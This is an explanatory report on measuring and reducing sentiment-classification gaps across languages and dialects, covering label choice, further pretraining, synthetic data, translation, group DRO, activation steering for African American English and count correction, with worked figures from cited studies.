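When star ratings serve as labels, a model's score depends heavily on which stars count as positive and negative. In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three encoders on Google reviews, first with one star as negative and five as positive, then with two as negative and four as positive. The American reviews all came from New York City. The table gives average macro-F1 and the share of reviews that were negative.

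| Variety | Macro-F1, 1 against 5 stars | Macro-F1, 2 against 4 stars | Negative share, 1 against 5 | Negative share, 2 against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 93.5 | 86.5 | 26% | 32% |
| Australian | 97.2 | 81.8 | 17% | 24% |
| British | 96.9 | 84.2 | 17% | 22% |
| Indian | 95.0 | 75.6 | 21% | 15% |

The encoders did slightly better on Indian reviews than on American ones with extreme ratings, but 11 points worse with milder ratings. Indian customers may use two and four stars differently, or put mild opinions in words that are harder to classify. The mix of labels may also be a cause, because the negative share fell only in the Indian reviews, and the same false-alarm rate lowers macro-F1 more when negative reviews are rarer.

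Translated labels, like those in *NusaX*, are another substitute. They rely on readers of the original and the translation reacting alike. *CULEMO* (2025) tested a similar assumption for emotions by having at least five native speakers in each of several countries label the same 400 events. The labels from India diverged from those of the other countries. Better translation may not help much, since in *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of Wikipedia articles about wars, annotators agreed about as often when a translation had small flaws as when it was perfect, and they agreed little about sentiment.

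### Politeness and criticism

Communities also differ in how they express criticism, as in the softened Japanese complaints. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) measured a similar difference within English. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, feedback that non-native speakers wrote to fellow students scored 0.465 on average, compared with 0.413 for native speakers. The difference was significant but small, at 0.285 standard deviations.

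The non-native speakers may have been kinder, reviewed better work, or been just as critical in more polite words. In the last case, the higher score is a misreading. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. One way to check would be to ask the students to mark the same work. If both groups gave the same marks but the non-native speakers' comments still scored higher, the difference would come from how they phrase criticism or how the tool scores their English.

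## Methods for reducing the gaps and how well they worked

Changing a model's settings can close some gaps. For example, restoring the Nepali vowel signs raised NepBERTa's score by 8 points. Closing most gaps requires new text, new labels or a different way of training, and several of these methods help some languages more than others or lower the scores of languages that were doing well.

### Further pretraining

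If an encoder is weak in a language, developers can continue its pretraining on more text in that language, which requires no sentiment labels. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, created AfroXLMR by continuing XLM-R's pretraining on 17 African languages at once, nine of which were absent from XLM-R's original training text. The added text also included English, French and Arabic, which improved transfer from those languages to the African ones. The extra text probably explains why Kinyarwanda ranked much higher in the AfriSenti results with AfroXLMR-large than with XLM-R-large.

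Much of the text available in small languages is religious, which prepares a model poorly for classifying tweets. Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025), in *AfroXLMR-Social*, therefore collected 3.56 million sentences from X and news sites in 14 African languages, removed any that also appeared in their test sets, and continued AfroXLMR's pretraining on the rest. The table gives macro-F1 on AfriSenti before and after this additional pretraining for nine of the 14 test languages.

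| Language | New sentences | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 671,672 | 79.3 | 81.7 | +2.3 |
| Amharic | 633,634 | 50.1 | 57.2 | +7.1 |
| Tigrinya | 212,172 | 22.5 | 24.5 | +2.1 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 165,712 | 52.9 | 62.3 | +9.5 |
| Oromo | 93,016 | 20.1 | 24.3 | +4.2 |
| Swahili | 46,834 | 28.3 | 61.4 | +33.2 |
| Twi | 8,681 | 47.2 | 56.0 | +8.8 |
| Algerian Arabic | none | 52.2 | 64.6 | +12.4 |
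| Xitsonga | none | 35.4 | 38.8 | +3.4 |
| Average of all 14 | | 51.4 | 58.2 | +6.8 |

Every language gained, but Swahili accounts for a third of the total gain, and the average gain without it is 4.8 points. Swahili's starting score looks like the result of a failed training run. With three labels, a classifier that gives every tweet the same label scores at most 33, and Muhammad and colleagues got 63.4 in Swahili from AfroXLMR-large without social media pretraining, though they may have used a measure that gives higher scores.

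The gains were also only weakly related to the number of new sentences. Twi gained more from 9,000 sentences than Hausa did from 670,000, and Algerian Arabic gained 12 points with no added Algerian text. Training on informal writing may matter as much as training on the particular language, and Algerian Arabic may have benefited from the Moroccan text.

The method did little for Oromo and Tigrinya, the two lowest-scoring languages. Both still depended on transfer from other languages, and the gap between Hausa and Oromo shrank only from 59 points to 57. The Oromo and Tigrinya scores were also erratic. Belay and colleagues tried a less demanding version that continues pretraining only on the unlabelled texts of a related task. With texts from a hate speech dataset, Oromo rose to 43.0 and Tigrinya fell to 16.2. With texts from an emotion dataset, Tigrinya fell to 10.8.

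More pretraining can also undo earlier gains. In hate speech detection, pretraining on the social media text raised the Tigrinya score from 50.2 to 55.9, but further pretraining on the emotion texts lowered it to 32.7. Belay's team suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before.

The AfroXLMR-Social paper concludes that its model outperforms LLMs on all three of its tasks, but its own summary gives GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.6 on sentiment and its best encoder 57.7. The LLM scores are slightly inflated because they use the best of five prompts. Even so, the main reasons to adapt an encoder for sentiment are now lower cost and keeping customers' texts in-house.

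### Labels from the language or from a relative

Further pretraining does not replace labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues tested encoders on Setswana without giving them any sentiment labels. Their macro-F1 scores were 8.7 to 20.6, no better than guessing and far below those of both the fine-tuned encoders and GPT-5 with a few examples.

When a language has few labelled texts, adding data from a related language works better than adding English data. *BhashaSetu* (2026) combines a small labelled set in one language with a set from a better-resourced one. With 8,000 labelled Bengali texts, its method reached an F1 of 0.94 using Hindi and 0.89 using English. With only 100 Bengali texts and 500 from the other language, the scores were 0.62 and 0.57. Pooling the two sets gave only 0.43 and 0.41, so in this test the method of combining the data mattered more than the choice of the other language.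 Sentiment labels carried over with little loss between national varieties of English, which are much closer to each other.

Borrowed labels work poorly when the encoder places the borrowing language's texts in a shifted region of its vector space. Realignment tries to remove this shift by using translated sentence pairs to pull the vectors of matching words together. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) reports that realignment raised average scores by up to 10 points in low-resource languages that the encoder had not seen in pretraining, but slightly lowered scores in high-resource and medium-resource languages.

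Pooling labels from several languages can also teach a model to treat the language itself as a sign of sentiment. For example, if 86% of the English reviews in a training set are positive but only 68% of the Arabic ones are, the model can learn to associate English with praise. The usual fix is to weight each text by how rare its label is within its language. If 80% of a language's reviews are positive, each negative review then counts four times as much as a positive one.

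*Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning* (2024) tests class weights computed separately for each language on Amazon reviews in several languages. XLM-R's accuracy was 59.6% when the mix of labels was the same in every language, 58.6% when it differed, and 59.4% when it differed but the training used weights. The imbalance lowered accuracy only slightly, and the weights, which require only a count of labels per language, recovered most of the loss. They do not address the other problem with pooling labels across languages. Levy and colleagues found that fine-tuning on five languages instead of one widened the differences between identity groups.

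### Training data written by a language model

An LLM can write labelled examples for languages that lack them. A developer asks for, say, 100 negative Swahili reviews and fine-tunes an encoder on them. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) tested this in 11 languages with four open-weight LLMs. Their best method for sentiment gave the LLM ten real examples per label in the target language, then had the same LLM reject its own bad samples. They compared XLM-R fine-tuned on 100 synthetic texts per label with XLM-R fine-tuned on 100 human-written texts per label. These are the macro-F1 scores for seven of the languages.

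| Language | Human-written texts | Synthetic texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 65.8 | 66.8 | +1.0 |
| English | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| Indonesian | 90.4 | 85.2 | −5.2 |
| Thai | 80.1 | 74.1 | −6.0 |
| Telugu | 82.5 | 72.4 | −10.2 |
| Slovenian | 83.4 | 72.5 | −10.9 |
| Swahili | 75.1 | 60.3 | −14.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 78.3 | 71.6 | −6.7 |

The substitute works worst for the languages that need it most. English and German lost 1.4 points on average, while the other nine languages lost 7.9. The ranking within the table is rough because the datasets cover different subjects in different languages, but the gap between the two groups is consistent with how LLMs learn, since a model trained on little text in a language such as Swahili writes it poorly.

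Replacing the real local examples in the prompt with English ones lowered the average by nearly 6 points, to 66.0. So the method still needs someone who can supply 20 labelled texts in the language, and that person could probably label 200 in a day or two, about as many as NepBERTa needed to do well in Nepali.

Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* that an LLM is more useful for writing training data than for classifying. They trained smaller models on texts generated by Llama 3 70B and compared the results with Llama's own labels. The smaller models scored up to 40 points higher in low-resource languages when sorting virtual assistant requests by intent.

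Sentiment was the exception, as XLM-R fine-tuned on synthetic texts never outperformed Llama. It came close in low-resource languages only after training on all 400 texts, and stayed about 5 points behind in high-resource languages. Fine-tuning a smaller LLM on the texts consistently beat Llama, but could take as much computing as running Llama itself. Some runs in the low-resource languages did worse than chance because the model overfitted, memorising the synthetic texts and failing on real ones. Adding more synthetic texts soon stopped helping, because they resemble one another more than human texts do.

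Llama 3 is an old model, and a current one would probably write better Swahili. It would also classify Swahili better, so the comparison may not change much.

A developer can generate dialect text in the same way, but checking it is hard. When Sami and colleagues translated questions into Bengali dialects, the standard automatic measures of translation quality were unreliable because speakers space words inconsistently. The same phrase for "does not feel good" can be written as one word or three, and the measures count the difference as an error. Native speakers had to correct the questions.

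### Translation into English

Translating a text into English before classifying it lets a firm use any English model it trusts, without needing labeled data in the original language. *Fine-tuning multilingual language models in Twitter/X sentiment analysis* (2024) tested this on tweets about Ukraine and Russia in Central European languages. The LLMs did better on English translations than on the original tweets in the great majority of settings, and better with DeepL, a commercial translator, than with an open alternative.

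Translation did not remove the gap between languages. Nearly all the models did worse in Polish than in the other languages, with or without translation, and often labelled positive Polish tweets as negative. Polish had about as many training tweets as Hungarian, so a shortage of labels does not explain the gap. The cause could be how Poles write about the war or how the annotators labelled the tweets.

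The advantage of translating has probably shrunk since 2024, as current LLMs label Nepali tweets about as well as the best Nepali encoder without any translation. Translation can still distort tone. For example, a literal English version of "gyae gyimii" is harsher than the Twi. The drawback is greater for AAE. Rewriting every tweet in standard English before labeling stops the labels from depending on the dialect, but it does so by removing the dialect, and it can lose tone as well.

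Mabokela and colleagues found that, with the tweets left untranslated, English instructions gave slightly better F1 than instructions in the tweet's own language. The relative improvement was 1.0% for Sepedi and 1.5% for Setswana.

### Training for the worst-off language

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training texts. If 90% of the texts are English, English supplies 90% of the objective, and the model can do well on it while failing in a small language. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied an objective that looks only at the group with the largest error:

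minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₙ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Lᵢ is the average loss on group i, where loss is a measure of error that training is meant to lower. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

Switching abruptly from one language to another would make training unstable, so the program gives each language a weight and gradually shifts weight towards the languages with high losses. At each step, it multiplies every weight by e raised to the power (step size × loss), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

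| | Hausa | Twi | Oromo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight before | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After multiplying | 0.368 | 0.428 | 0.550 |
| After rescaling | 0.274 | 0.318 | 0.408 |

Training then updates the model's parameters to reduce 0.274 × Hausa loss + 0.318 × Twi loss + 0.408 × Oromo loss. If this lowers the Oromo loss, the next step shifts less weight to Oromo. If the losses never changed, Oromo would have 91% of the weight after ten steps.

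That could easily happen with real data. Annotators agreed poorly on the Oromo tweets in AfriSenti, and no model can reach a low loss on labels that are close to arbitrary. The method cannot distinguish a neglected language from a badly labelled one, so it could put most of the weight on noisy labels. *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation* (Zhou, Levy and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by subtracting from each language's loss the loss that an ordinarily trained model reaches on it. A language then gains weight when the model falls short of what is achievable on it, rather than because the language is hard.

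Large models also cause difficulty because they can fit their training data perfectly, which leaves almost no loss in any group to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the hardest group consisted of sentence pairs with misleading negations. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group only from 65.7% to 66.4%. When they stopped training before the model had memorised the data, Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

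Results across languages are more modest. Zhou and colleagues trained translation models on a dataset in which 50% of the sentences were German, 36% French, 10% Tamil and 4% Turkish. They scored translations into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training method | German | French | Tamil | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.0 | 30.3 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 24.0 |
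| Small languages sampled more often | 29.3 | 31.6 | 16.3 | 21.9 | 24.8 |
| Group DRO | 26.7 | 29.1 | 15.8 | 21.9 | 23.4 |
| Softened group DRO | 29.7 | 31.8 | 16.5 | 22.3 | 25.1 |

Group DRO raised the score for Turkish by 2 points, left Tamil unchanged, and lowered German by 3 points. The softened version of Group DRO, which limits how far the weights can move from each language's share of the data, improved every language except German, which fell by 0.3 points.

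The simpler method in the second row achieves much of that gain. It samples training sentences in proportion to each language's share raised to the power 1/5, which increases Turkish from 4% of the sentences to about 18% and reduces German from 50% to 31%. Softened group DRO scores 0.3 points higher on average, which may not justify the extra work, at least for a first attempt.

In speech recognition, *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports that a related method lowered the character error rate for the worst-performing of 18 languages by about 9% (relative) when all the languages had equal data. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, apply the same kind of weights to pretraining. Their program checks which target languages are improving most slowly and draws more text from the source languages that help those most. Models trained this way on six large European languages predicted text in eight others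 better than models trained with equal sampling. For Ukrainian, the program drew more Russian text. The method added about 15% to the gradient computation in one setup and about 25% to the memory. The eight targets included Danish, Dutch and Polish, which have plenty of text, so the method remains untested on languages with little text.

All of this evidence comes from tasks other than sentiment. A sentiment classifier would probably gain a few points in the languages where it performs worst, if the labels in those languages are reliable.

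### The levelling-down objection

Developers can shrink the gap between groups by making a model worse for the groups it serves better, as the three invented models showed. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that this "levelling down" happens routinely when developers enforce equal scores across groups, and that it harms people without benefiting anyone. Someone who cares only about equality must prefer everyone being equally badly off to some people doing better than others.

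This objection applies less to Group DRO than to a rule that minimises the gap, because making Hausa worse never improves the Group DRO objective by itself. But Hausa's loss has no effect on the objective as long as another language has a higher one. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two models and three languages. The first model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, and the second has a loss of 1.0 in all three. Group DRO selects the second because its largest loss is 0.1 lower, even though its losses in the other two languages are ten times higher.

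Few people would make that choice, and the softened version does not make it either. In the example, it lets the weight on the worst language rise from 33% to at most 54%. The first model then scores 0.64 and the second 1.0, so the first is chosen because lower is better. Another option is to keep the loss in every language below a fixed ceiling. Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, tested this method alongside one that minimises the largest loss, and both raised the average and the lowest scores on two other language tasks. A ceiling reflects the idea that every language deserves a usable model, which many people will find easier to defend than equality.

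When the gap is between languages, a firm can often avoid the conflict. It knows, or can detect, whether a review is in German or Turkish, so it can keep the old model for German and use the retrained one for Turkish. The firm then has to maintain two models, but no German customer loses anything. The levelling-down objection is strongest where a single model has to serve everyone, or where nobody can reliably tell which group a text belongs to.

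### Unreliable dialect labels

Group methods require identifying which training texts are in a given dialect, which can be difficult. When Deas and colleagues checked the web pages that a statistical model scored as most likely to be African American English (AAE), only 23% had any AAE features.

Errors of this size hide the gap that the method should close. Suppose a sentiment model's loss is 0.9 on real AAE and 0.3 on other English. If only 23% of the texts labelled AAE really are, that group's loss is

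0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.3 = 0.44

The gap then appears to be 0.14 instead of 0.6, and more than three quarters of any extra weight goes to texts that are not in AAE. The statistical model was built on tweets, so it is probably more accurate on tweets than on web pages, but a training set of tweets would still contain some of this error.

Group DRO needs group labels only during training, which partly answers the objection. The finished model classifies a tweet without knowing its dialect, so a developer would never have to guess a customer's dialect. The developer could pay AAE speakers to identify the dialect of a few thousand training texts. Those speakers could also label the polarity, which would avoid misreadings by outside annotators. The developer would then have a good set of AAE labels, and ordinary fine-tuning on them may produce most of the improvement.

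### Activation steering

Researchers can change how an open-weight LLM treats a dialect without retraining the model. An LLM processes text in layers, and each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to these states while the model runs.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the researchers first ran 7,000 AAE tweets and their standard English versions through each model. In every layer they subtracted the hidden state for the standard version from the one for the AAE version, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, v, that points from standard English towards AAE. Next they chose the layers. They scrambled the tokens that carry dialect features, restored the original state in one layer at a time, and kept the four layers where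 this did most to make the model continue AAE text in AAE. In those four layers, the hidden state of each token becomes

new state = old state + β × w × v

where w is the layer's share of the effect and β sets the overall strength.

The method was meant to stop models from continuing African American English (AAE) text in standard English, and it did this well. Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which were which. They judged the steered continuation the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%.

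The researchers tested sentiment only by checking how often a model gave an AAE tweet and its standard version the same label. The table compares steering with the unchanged models and with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters.

| Model | Unchanged | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 78% | 86% |
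| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 55% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 56% | 65% |

Steering produced higher agreement than fine-tuning for every model, but agreement doesn't measure accuracy. A model that labelled every tweet neutral would score 100% agreement, so steering could raise these figures just by making "neutral" more common. Nobody labelled the tweets' sentiment by hand, so it is unclear whether the steered labels are closer to what AAE speakers would say. Llama and DeepSeek changed their labels nearly as often between two AAE versions of a tweet as between dialects, so some of their gain may be greater stability that has little to do with dialect.

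Steering raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 5% on standard English for five of the models and by 19% for Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic rose or fell by at most 2.5 points. The method needs access to a model's hidden states, so a firm that uses a commercial LLM through its vendor cannot apply it. It also depends on dialect labels, which for these tweets were inferred from users' locations and social networks.

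### Correcting the totals

A firm that wants only the share of positive reviews can leave the model alone and correct its count. With r for recall on positive texts, f for the false positive rate, p for the true share and q for the share that the model reports, the earlier formula was

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Multiplying out gives q = f + p × (r − f). Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by (r − f) gives

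p = (q − f) / (r − f)

or, in words,

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the Japanese sample of Rajiv and colleagues, the encoder had a recall of 0.924 and a false positive rate of 0.156, and it reported 54.0% of the reviews as positive. The correction is

(0.540 − 0.156) / (0.924 − 0.156) = 0.384 / 0.768 = 0.500

which is exactly right. It has to be, because the rates come from the same 500 reviews. On a new batch the rates are only estimates. Each rests on 250 reviews, and their uncertainty alone gives the corrected share a margin of about 3.6 points either way, nearly as large as the 4-point error that the correction removes. A firm would want a few thousand labelled reviews before trusting it.

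The correction fails when the error rates in use differ from those in the labelled sample. Suppose an analyst measures the rates on Japanese reviews and applies them to French ones. The encoder's reported share for French, 49.8%, is already almost perfect. The correction turns this into

(0.498 − 0.156) / 0.768 = 0.445

and so replaces an error of 0.2 points with one of 5.5. The same thing can happen within a language, if next year's customers complain more bluntly or the firm moves from reviews to tweets. One warning sign is an impossible answer. If the model reports 10% positive where the false positive rate is supposed to be 15.6%, the formula gives a negative share, and the rates must be wrong for that batch.

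The formula also amplifies errors in the reported share more when the model is weak, because it divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. That difference is 0.768 for the Japanese encoder. For a model with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 it is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes an error of five. The languages with the weakest models therefore benefit least, and they also tend to have the fewest labelled texts for measuring the two rates.

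Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. The 39 Japanese complaints that the encoder labelled positive keep that label, and the formula does not identify them. A second model is more useful for individual customers, since the LLMs classified most of those 39 correctly. Rajiv and colleagues calculate that taking the right answer whenever any of their four models had it would give 98.0% accuracy in both languages, compared with 96.2 to 96.8% for the best single model. That figure is an upper limit, because when the models disagree about a new review, the firm does not know which is right.
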